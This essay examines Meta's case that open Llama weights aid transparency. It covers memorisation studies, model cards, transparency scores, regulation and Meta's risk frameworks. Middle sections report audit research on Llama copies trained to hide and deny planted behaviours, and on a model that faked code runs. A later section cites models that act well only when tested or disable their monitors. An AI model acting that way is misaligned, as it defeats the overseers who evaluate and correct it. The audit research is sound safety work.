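# Meta's Llama model cards, open weights as transparency, and the Llama 4 benchmark dispute

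## Meta's argument that open weights make a model inspectable

Llama is a family of large language models, AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Meta, the owner of Facebook, began releasing them in 2023. It let people download Llama's weights and run the models themselves, while OpenAI and Google kept their leading models on their own servers. Most of Meta's reasons concerned competition and access, but one was transparency, because outsiders can examine a model they hold in ways they cannot examine a closed one. How much transparency the weights provide depends on what a person wants to find out. Anyone who has them can measure some properties of a model directly, but other facts can come only from the company that trained it.

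A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set automatically during training, and the code to run them. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights. Nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at its weights, so a person has to run the model or analyse the calculations inside it to find out.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its developer withholds information about the data and training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition of an "open-source model". It requires free terms of use, the code, and enough information about the data for someone else to build an equivalent model. Meta uses the term more loosely and applies it to Llama.

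Meta released Llama 2 within a year of the first models, Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Llama 4 in April 2025. It then formed a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and shifted its effort to models that it could keep proprietary, as The Nightly recounted in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*. In August 2026 it returned to open weights with a smaller model called Muse Glimmer.

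### How Meta has put the case

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", and in the passage that Fortune (2025) quotes, he argued that it would give more people access and keep a few companies from holding all the power. As part of his case for safety, he argued that open systems are more transparent and that many people can scrutinise them, as they do with open-source software.

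Meta (2025) made the fullest version of this argument in section 2.2 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, a February 2025 document on how it would handle models that might help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta claimed that an open approach gives "a greater degree of transparency as to how a model works", which leads people to understand AI better and trust it more. It also argued that openness lets it work with outside experts on its own risk evaluations and lets the wider community "independently assess the capabilities of our models". Because developers build models in rounds, Meta expects outsiders' findings to improve later models and risk evaluation methods in general. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the post that announced the framework, Meta said more briefly that it learns from other people's assessments.

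The phrase "how a model works" can mean how the model behaves and what happens inside it, which a person with the weights can study. It can also mean how the company made the model and what it found in testing. Meta did not claim that weights supply both kinds of knowledge, and the section lists research papers and model cards (short documents on a model's make-up, training, intended uses, test results and limits) alongside the weights. The fair reading of the argument is that weights let outsiders check what is in the documents.

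Five months later, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but he made no argument about inspection.

Meta published the second version of the framework in April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeping many of the old sentences but making small, easily missed edits. In 2025, Meta's list of what it shares for transparency began with weights, followed by papers and model cards. The 2026 list begins with research papers, followed by preparedness reports, the longer safety reports that Meta now promises for each frontier release. Weights come last, and only where sharing them is "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". Meta also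 dropped the sentence declaring its intention "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". It still says the community can examine its models for itself, but adds the qualifier "when open sourcing models".

The newer text changes only the default. Meta's 2025 intention to release models was already subject to the framework's own processes, which could block a release. Meta now also promises reports on closed models, so the public would get a document even where it gets no weights. But readers of such a report have no copy of the model on which to test its claims.

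By August 2026, when Zuckerberg published the essay *The Future is for Everyone*, the case for openness rested almost entirely on the distribution of power. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay, 16 of "open source" and none of "Llama". Zuckerberg comes closest to the old argument about inspection when he says, of cybersecurity, that open-source systems have proved more secure because "more people can identify vulnerabilities" and fix them. He also expects billions of people to scrutinise their personal AI agents, but they would do so by using them, which doesn't require the weights. He does make one proposal for inspecting models directly, which is that AI companies give governments intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, to use and review. That is more than an ordinary open release provides, but only governments would receive it.

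Free access to a model on Meta's servers would go a good way towards spreading the use of AI, even without releasing the weights, and the essay promises such access to billions of people. But outsiders need the weights, or comparable access, to inspect a model independently.

### What an outsider can do with the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an auditor might have. With black-box access, the auditor sends the system questions and reads the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access but does not provide outside-the-box access.

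The clearest benefit of open weights is that researchers can repeat each other's tests. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, but downloaded weights stay the same, so two laboratories that disagree can run the same test on the same model.

Anyone who runs a model's weights can also see its exact output probabilities. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A chatbot user normally sees only the token that the system picked. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to measure how much of particular books a model had memorised. It tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta had used to train Llama.

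Their method moves a window of 100 tokens through a book, ten characters at a time. At each stop it takes the first 50 tokens as given and computes the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the window. Because $p$ is the product of fifty probabilities, a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance reproduces the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised when $p$ was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. A single run of the text through the model yields all fifty probabilities, so they could calculate $p$ without generating the passage repeatedly.

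To check whether a threshold of one in a thousand was too generous, the researchers ran the test on books that Llama 3.1 could not have memorised because they were published after its training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in one 2025 novel reached even $10^{-13}$ per cent, so the threshold is, if anything, too strict.

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Its average memorisation rate over random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, a figure that a defendant in a copyright suit could cite to argue that memorisation is a rare bug. But passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with a probability of 1% or more covered 91%. For *The Alchemist*, coverage at the 0.1% threshold was about 49%, compared with 4% and 6%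 for models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, supplying only a new chapter heading whenever it stopped. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

This finding is a very strong case for Meta's argument because it is awkward for the company, an average would have concealed it, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work. But researchers can detect memorized books without a model's weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic has never published. With Llama's weights, researchers could also measure memorization throughout each book, on a scale that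 allows comparison between models.

Reading activations ought to be the most distinctive benefit of open weights, since conversation gives no access to them, but the evidence for it so far is mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of doubting AI regulation, and then trained them not to admit it. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the denials, which made 56 models. An AI agent had to identify the behaviour by questioning the model, and it could submit ten guesses. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

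The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The researchers then added tools for reading or altering activations, such as the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features a person can name. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training in denial. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger denial training. The best tool, at 58%, had a second AI write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, and used no activations.

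In one model, the agent found the behaviour concerning AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With each of two prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15.

The weights are still useful to an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues could not have built their test without a model they could retrain. The best prompting tools also depend on controlling the exact text that goes into the model. Anyone running the weights has that control, but a customer of a hosted service has it only if the company allows it. The agent never saw any training data, but some tools worked by getting the model to produce similar text. One model praised researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic,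 which gave the agent its lead. The developer of such a model could have shown an auditor the training data, though *AuditBench* does not measure how much that would have helped.

A downloader can also look for hidden behaviour by training the model further. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) assume that a model with an existing tendency needs little training to show it openly. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its parameters change, then divide the resulting score by the score after unrestricted training. A high ratio suggests that the behaviour was already there.

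They first built five pairs of models, planting a behaviour in one model of each pair. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to tell the paired models apart, but limited training separated all five pairs. They then turned to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which an earlier search through many prompts had caught pretending to have run code. With 5% of the trainable numbers free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for faked code runs and zero for angry outbursts at the user and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

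The method's obvious weakness is that the auditor must already suspect something specific. Kane and colleagues did not try it on Llama or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. They also point out that a company could let auditors use the method through a paid training service without releasing the weights, but an auditor of an open-weight model does not have to wait for the company to offer such a service.

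### What the weights do not show

Training data is the largest gap. Weights can sometimes prove that a text was in the data, but hardly ever that it was absent. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* is in the Books3 dataset, and Kadrey was a plaintiff in a copyright suit that Meta won. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the novel from Llama 3.1 70B, so someone with only the weights might have concluded that Meta had never used it. The result also depends on how testers prompt the model. When the researchers gave it 800 tokens of lead-in rather than 50, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

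A model's ability to reproduce passages from a book does not prove that it was trained on that book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations from sources including the King James Bible, which the model had probably learned from other texts.

Publishers and authors were suing Meta over its data, which gives the company a reason to keep quiet about it (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Releasing the weights adds to the legal risk. If a court decided that a model contains a copy of a book, every download of the weights might count as distributing that copy, as Cooper and colleagues point out, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers doesn't distribute such copies. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy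 reason for the law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, and Meta could fairly complain if it did.

A download also leaves out the versions that the company discarded. Developers train many variants and publish the one they choose, so outsiders can study the released model without learning which variants it was chosen over or why. This became a public dispute in April 2025, when Meta promoted Llama 4 with the leaderboard score of a variant it had not released. Outsiders can also rerun the tests that Meta reports, but they can't tell from the weights which other tests Meta ran or what the results were.

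When a company puts a model into a product, it adds instructions, filters and tools, so the assistant that people talk to in WhatsApp may behave quite differently from the model alone. Querying the assistant is a better way to study that behavior than inspecting the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that queries to a running system accurately reflect how it behaves in practice, and treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. An auditor of Meta's products would want that access as well as the weights.

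### Whether Llama is open source

The Open Source Initiative has objected to Meta's use of the term "open source" since Llama 2. Its first complaint was about the licence. An open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* the Initiative accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the charge for Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, agreeing with the Free Software Foundation's evaluation of the Llama 3.1 licence. When Llama 4 appeared, a reply on the Initiative's forum quoted a licence clause that withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union.

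That clause matters for inspection because Meta's argument relies on "the broader community" to assess its models, and a researcher living in Paris had no licence from Meta to run these models.

The complaint about information is more serious. In October 2024 the Initiative published a definition of open-source AI under which people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system, as Axios reported in *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Inspecting a model depends on the freedom to study it. Earlier drafts of the definition had asked for sufficient information about training data as well as code and weights, and Llama fell short of them, according to The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists*. Some developers meet that kind of standard. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training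 data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. A researcher can search that data to find out whether OLMo trained on a certain novel, but for Llama has to infer this from the probabilities the model assigns to text, and may get the answer wrong.

Meta replied that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions do not capture the complexity of current models. Its spokesperson Faith Eischen also told The Verge, as relayed by OODA Loop, that the company would keep working with the Initiative to make AI more accessible "regardless of technical definitions". This is a weak defence of the open source label, because the Initiative had just written a definition for AI. It is a stronger defence of publishing weights, because the Harry Potter measurements required the weights and a copy of the book, and the results did not depend on what Meta called the model.

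According to ICT Business, Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work. This resolved the licensing half of the disagreement, but the licence does not require Meta to disclose what the model trained on.

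## What the Llama model cards disclose

Readers who want to know how Meta made a model depend mainly on its model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to state each model's intended use and to report its test results separately for the groups of people and conditions relevant to that use.

### The Llama 4 card, field by field

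The card that Meta (2025) published with Llama 4 covers two models, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them for each token.

| Field | What Meta gives | Number, method or assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 17 billion active parameters in each; 109 billion in total for Scout, 400 billion for Maverick | Numbers |
| Training tokens | About 40 trillion for Scout, 22 trillion for Maverick | Numbers |
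| Training data | Public and licensed data, plus data from Meta's products | Description that names no outside source |
| Computing | 5.0 million and 2.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | Numbers |
| Emissions | 1,999 tons of CO2 equivalent, or zero after counting clean electricity purchases | Numbers, with a link to the method |
| Benchmarks | Scores beside those of older Llama models | Numbers and part of the method |
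| Safeguards | Aims of the safety training, a suggested system prompt, a list of filters | Method without results |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests that experts designed | Outline of a method, no result |
| Child safety | Data filtering, expert review, adversarial testing | Outline of a method, no result |
| Cyberattack | Threat modelling and test challenges | Outline of a method and an assurance |

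The figures for size, tokens and computing are the best part of the card, because a reader can check them against each other. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. That gives about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for Scout and $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ for Maverick. Spread over the hours Meta reports, each chip would have done roughly 230 to 260 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of an H100's maximum, which is believable. Anyone who downloads the models can also count the parameters.

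Meta gives much less detail about the training data. It discloses that the data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and conversations with Meta AI, but it doesn't name any datasets or licensors or give proportions. The card also doesn't mention that Meta trained the models partly to imitate Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training and that outsiders could not download. In its launch post, Meta credited the models' quality to this "distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth".

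In the benchmark table, Meta compares Llama 4 only with its own earlier models. Maverick scores 69.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 49.0 for Llama 3.1 405B. Not every result flatters the new models. Scout is slightly behind the older Llama 3.3 70B on a coding test, and Maverick trails Llama 3.1 405B on a multilingual question-answering test by 31.7 to 34.3. (The LMArena score that Meta advertised at launch is not in the table, and it belonged to a different version of Maverick.)

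Meta breaks down few of these results as Mitchell and colleagues proposed. For instance, it gives one average for mathematics across several languages, so a Thai speaker can't tell how well the model works in Thai. The card also doesn't mention that the models understand images only in English. That limit appears in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta's page for developers.

The safety passages contain no scores. Meta says it trained Llama 4 to refuse fewer harmless requests and to sound less "preachy", but it gives no refusal rate. It describes testing whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, but doesn't report the results. Meta states a conclusion only for cyberattacks, saying that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It doesn't name the challenges it set or say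 what score would have been cause for concern. Meta has a good reason to keep its weapons questions private, since they might help an attacker, but publishing the number of testers and the outcome would reveal much less. Meta had disclosed more a year earlier.

### The missing Llama 4 paper

The Llama 3.1 card of July 2024 has much the same layout and is no more informative about training data, which Meta described as about 15 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources". But Meta released those models with a very long paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which explained how the company had built and tested them.

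That paper reported uplift tests, which measure how much a model adds to what people could already do. In the weapons study, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with Llama as well. In the hacking study, 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, tried one challenge with only the internet and a similar one with Llama 3.1 405B as well. Meta found no significant uplift in either study. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), a companion Meta paper, tested Llama 3 alongside rival models. It covered eight security risks, including automated social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and autonomous attacks.

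Meta published the conclusion of its weapons study for Llama 3.1 but not the teams' scores, so readers had to trust Meta on the result. They did know the study's design and could criticize it, for example by objecting that six hours is too short for a model's help to show. The Llama 4 card describes no such design. Meta also replaced the Llama 3.1 card's phrase "uplift testing" with "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations", so it isn't clear whether it ran an uplift study on Llama 4.

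Meta did not publish a paper for Llama 4 comparable to its Llama 3 paper. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, makes this point. The OSAI Index, a European comparison of how open AI models are, also lists no paper, and it lists code only for running the models, not for training them. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) has a title similar to the Llama 3 paper's, but it is an independent survey compiled from information Meta had already made public.

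### Checking the ten-million-token window

Outsiders can test some of the card's claims. The boldest of these is about the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Meta gives ten million tokens for Scout, enough for dozens of long novels, and one million for Maverick.

Meta's own evidence in the card for long-context performance is a test in which the model translates between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, after reading a book about it. The scores, which measure how closely the output matches a reference translation, hardly depend on how much of the book the model gets. Maverick scored 54.0 into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. Into English, it scored 46.4 and 46.7. Scout scored slightly lower with the whole book than with half in both directions. The test shows that the models can use a long text, but one book is a small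 fraction of ten million tokens.

Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, ran a harder test within days of the launch. Its questions require a model to follow changes over a long story and to separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported the results at 120,000 tokens, which is just over 1% of Scout's advertised length. Scout scored 15.6%, Maverick scored 28.1%, no better than Llama 3.3 70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

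Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven early reports about Llama 4 on the companies hosting it, which needed several days to get their set-ups right. His complaint about early testing had some merit. Scout's score on Artificial Analysis's general index rose from 36 to 43 after the firm began accepting answers in a format it had previously marked wrong. But a correction of that size would not close the 75-percentage-point gap with Gemini.

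Strictly speaking, a context window is a limit on input, so Scout may well accept ten million tokens without understanding them. Few buyers would read the figure that way, and a card that reported comprehension at several lengths would have prevented the confusion. Fiction.live could expose the problem without the weights because its test needs only questions and answers. It could also test Gemini, whose weights Google has not released. Because Llama's weights are open, anyone who doubts Al-Dahle's explanation can set the models up properly and run the test again.

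### Meta's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares what AI companies disclose about their leading models. In the December 2025 edition, 34 of the 100 indicators cover how the model is made, including data, labour and computing; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use and effects. Each indicator is worth one point or nothing. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), Meta and six other companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six more. Two people scored every answer independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

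The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranked Meta first of ten companies in 2023, with 54 points out of 100. Meta scored 60 in 2024, when the average was 58, and 31 in 2025, when the average was 41. The 2023 and 2024 editions both assessed Llama 2, so the index never scored Llama 3's unusually full documentation.

Part of the fall comes from the index itself, which the team made harder in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. But most companies that faced the same questions lost far less than Meta, which dropped 29 points. Amazon dropped 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Only the French developer Mistral lost more, dropping 37, while IBM and the business software company Writer improved. Stricter questions alone therefore probably don't account for most of Meta's decline.

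The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, gave Meta 7 points for how it made the model, 12 for the model itself and 12 for the model's use. Meta scored zero on naming its public datasets, licensors and sources of synthetic data, and on explaining how it filtered the data. It also scored zero on describing the stages of training and the purpose of each, which a technical paper would normally include. When asked for the results of its risk tests, Meta pointed to its Frontier AI Framework, which contains no results for Llama 4. It scored zero on all five indicators about safety measures built into the model.

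Some of the marking was harsh. Meta submitted its 7.38 million chip-hours for four indicators and got no points, because the scorers wanted the number of operations, the length of the training run or the number of chips. It lost another point for giving power in watts instead of total energy, although multiplying the card's chip-hours by its wattage gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours. With all five points, Meta would have scored 36, still below the average.

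A more basic objection is that the index gives too little credit for releasing weights, which directly earns one point, the same as publishing an organisation chart. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, scored 46, yet nobody could measure book memorisation in Claude as precisely as Cooper and colleagues did in Llama. Meta made a similar argument when asked how fast its model runs on specified hardware. It replied that "any developer can benchmark inference" because the weights are public, but the scorers gave it no point for that answer.

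The index team replies that openness and transparency are different. As Stanford HAI put it, a model is open if the public can get its weights, and a company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Weights do not show how the company assessed risks or how people use the model. A company can be both open and transparent. IBM, for example, releases its weights and scored 95 on the index. Developers of open models scored higher on average in 2025, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba finished in the bottom half, while Writer scored 72 with a closed model.

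Meta is right about running speed, which outsiders can measure for themselves, and the scorers were inconsistent here. They accepted public code as a full description of the architecture, and gave Meta another point because anyone running the weights can see all the model's output. But few of the 69 points Meta missed cover information that outsiders can find for themselves. A downloader can't work out what Meta paid its data workers, which companies licensed data to it or what its weapons testers found. The index measures how much Meta has disclosed reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much researchers can learn about Llama.

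### What European law asks of open models

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and instructions for use public. The other two duties still apply because, according to the Act's preamble, releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

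Wan and colleagues expect the compulsory summary to make companies more open about data. Llama 4 came out before these duties took effect in August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply for that model.

None of the relief applies to models classed as posing systemic risk, meaning possible serious harm on a large scale (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Outside scrutiny works well when people can find a fault and the developer can fix it in the next version. It is a weaker safeguard against a model that could help cause a disaster, because the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The Act therefore requires developers of such models to test them and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

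The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. By the rule of thumb above, Llama 3.1 405B used over three times that amount. Scout and Maverick fall below the threshold if the computing used for Behemoth is not counted. Llama 4 would probably not qualify for the relief anyway, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse.

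## Meta's risk framework and its decisions on what to release

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to say in advance which risks they would refuse to accept. To keep this pledge, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, two months before the Llama 4 card. In it, Meta explained how the results of its hacking and weapons tests would decide whether it released a model.

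### The thresholds of 2025

The framework covered catastrophes caused by cyberattacks and by chemical or biological weapons. Meta worked backwards from the disasters it wanted to prevent, because it expected these to change less than the abilities of AI models. One was an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Meta then described a threat scenario, a way someone might cause that outcome. In this case, an AI system would carry out the whole attack for much less than criminals charge for the service. Meta then listed the abilities a model would need, such as solving difficult hacking exercises as well as a professional. Testers would look for those abilities first, and would test the scenario itself only if the model had all of them.

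The results would place a model at one of three risk thresholds. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model, which would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario in a way that Meta could not prevent. It would not release a high-risk model, which would give significant uplift but not enough to carry out a scenario. It could release a moderate-risk model, which would not give significant uplift.

Meta attached no numbers to these thresholds. It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive measures of uplift, so senior managers would decide with advice from experts. That was a fair description of the field, but without numbers, nobody outside Meta could tell from a test score which threshold a model had reached.

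The framework may not have covered Llama 4. In the introduction, Meta applied it to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. But the framework's formal definition of frontier AI, which Meta quotes in the change log of the 2026 version, included only models that "exceed" them. Llama 4 Maverick did well on some standard tests but trailed Google's best model badly on others, so it could plausibly meet the first description but not the second.

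The Llama 4 card gives no rating on Meta's risk scale. If the framework did apply, Meta must have judged the models to be moderate risk, since it released them. The card's unsupported assurance about cyberattacks is consistent with that rating.

### Weak points in the first version

"Uniquely enable" is a demanding test. If a model took a group of novices most of the way to a working weapon, but a hired chemist could have given them the same help, the model's contribution would be substantial but not unique. Meta could answer that stopping development is a drastic step, and that the "high" threshold was meant to cover such cases.

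That answer relies on a clear distinction between high and critical risk, but the distinction was unclear. Meta would not release a model with either rating until it had reduced the risk to moderate. The main difference was whether development continued in the meantime. A model that makes an impossible attack possible also gives significant uplift, so testers who watched novices succeed with its help could have defended either rating. In Meta's table, a model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate its risk, and high-risk only if it did not enable any scenario. A model that enabled a scenario but whose risk Meta could mitigate therefore fit neither rating.

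Meta could also revise a critical rating. It would pause development and look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the disaster. If it found one, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. Meta would then have been redesigning the test after seeing the result, although it makes sense to investigate before abandoning an expensive model.

The baseline was a more serious problem. Meta counted an outcome only if people could not already achieve it with "existing tools and resources", and it did not exclude other companies' AI from these. If a rival released a model that helped novices make a nerve agent, and a year later Meta tested one that helped just as much, Meta's model would add nothing by this baseline.

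Meta could fairly say that withholding its own model would then protect nobody. This argument is hard to fault for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each can use the last dangerous release to justify another. The argument is also weaker when the rival's model is a hosted service, because the rival can monitor it or switch it off, while Meta could not take back a model that people had downloaded.

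### What changed in April 2026

Meta rewrote the thresholds in the second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

| Threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop only with safeguards |
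| High | Gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: release only with validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario: release |

A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, so the model that helps novices would now count as high-risk. This largely resolves the complaint about "uniquely enable", which now applies only to part of the critical threshold. The two upper thresholds are also easier to tell apart, because the high threshold concerns deployment and the critical threshold mostly concerns development.

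Meta also fixed most of the problem with its baseline. An outcome now counts if people could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, so Meta can no longer justify a release by pointing to a rival's. But the glossary still describes uplift studies in which the comparison group may use "existing AI models", and a tester who followed that definition could again be measuring only the risk Meta's model adds to that of models already available.

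The new version is weaker in one respect, because Meta no longer says it will "stop development", a commitment that outsiders could easily hold it to. Under the new table, Meta may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it defines elsewhere in the document as moderate or lower. The practical difference may be small, since even in 2025 Meta could resume work on a critical model once it had adequate safeguards.

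Meta also added loss of control as a third risk domain, focusing on two ways people might lose control of AI. They might no longer be able to evaluate a system reliably before deployment, for example if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. They might also lose the ability to monitor it in use, for example if it disables its monitors.

And there are now some numbers. For cyberattacks, Meta gives a model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta can rate it moderate without harder tests. If a model has probability $p$ of solving an exercise on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

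$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

This reaches 75% when $p$ is only about 13%, so a model that usually fails can still trigger further testing. Until Meta completes that testing, it treats the model as high-risk and does not deploy it.

Meta's example for biological weapons is less reassuring. On BioTIER, a test of dangerous requests, the safeguards must produce a refusal or other safe response at least 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when someone uses known attack methods. A system could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the attackers' requests. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more dangerous models or deployments.

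### The promised reports and California's law

Meta now promises a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner". The report should give the risk rating, the test results, the safeguards and Meta's reasons for releasing the model. Meta also promises to update a report when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, and gives the example of a move from closed deployment to open release. It may withhold trade secrets, but must explain its reasons when it can do so safely.

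Meta also widened its definition of frontier AI. The new definition covers models that are trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations or are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models. Llama 4 used far less computing than that, but it might well have qualified on capability, and Meta would then have had to publish a report.

California law now requires some of this. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year and explain material changes within 30 days. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of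 their risk assessments and the results. A model card that contains the required information is enough. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 makes it riskier for Meta to ignore its own framework, but it lets Meta choose the thresholds. Meta could replace "stop" with "develop with mitigations" as long as it published the change and its reasons.

Meta's own executives also judge whether a model has passed. The second version of the framework puts the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk in charge of ratings and releases. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta announced independent board governance for model releases in August 2026.

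### Muse Spark, the first test

Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model that powered the Meta AI assistant, on 8 April 2026, one day after the date on the new framework. On launch day, Meta's post *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the findings of a safety report, though the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April.

Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone carry out one of its threat scenarios. It then added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for dangerous users, and lowered the rating to moderate. With these safeguards, the assistant scored 98.0% on the BioTIER refusal test. Meta rated cyberattack and loss-of-control risks moderate from the start.

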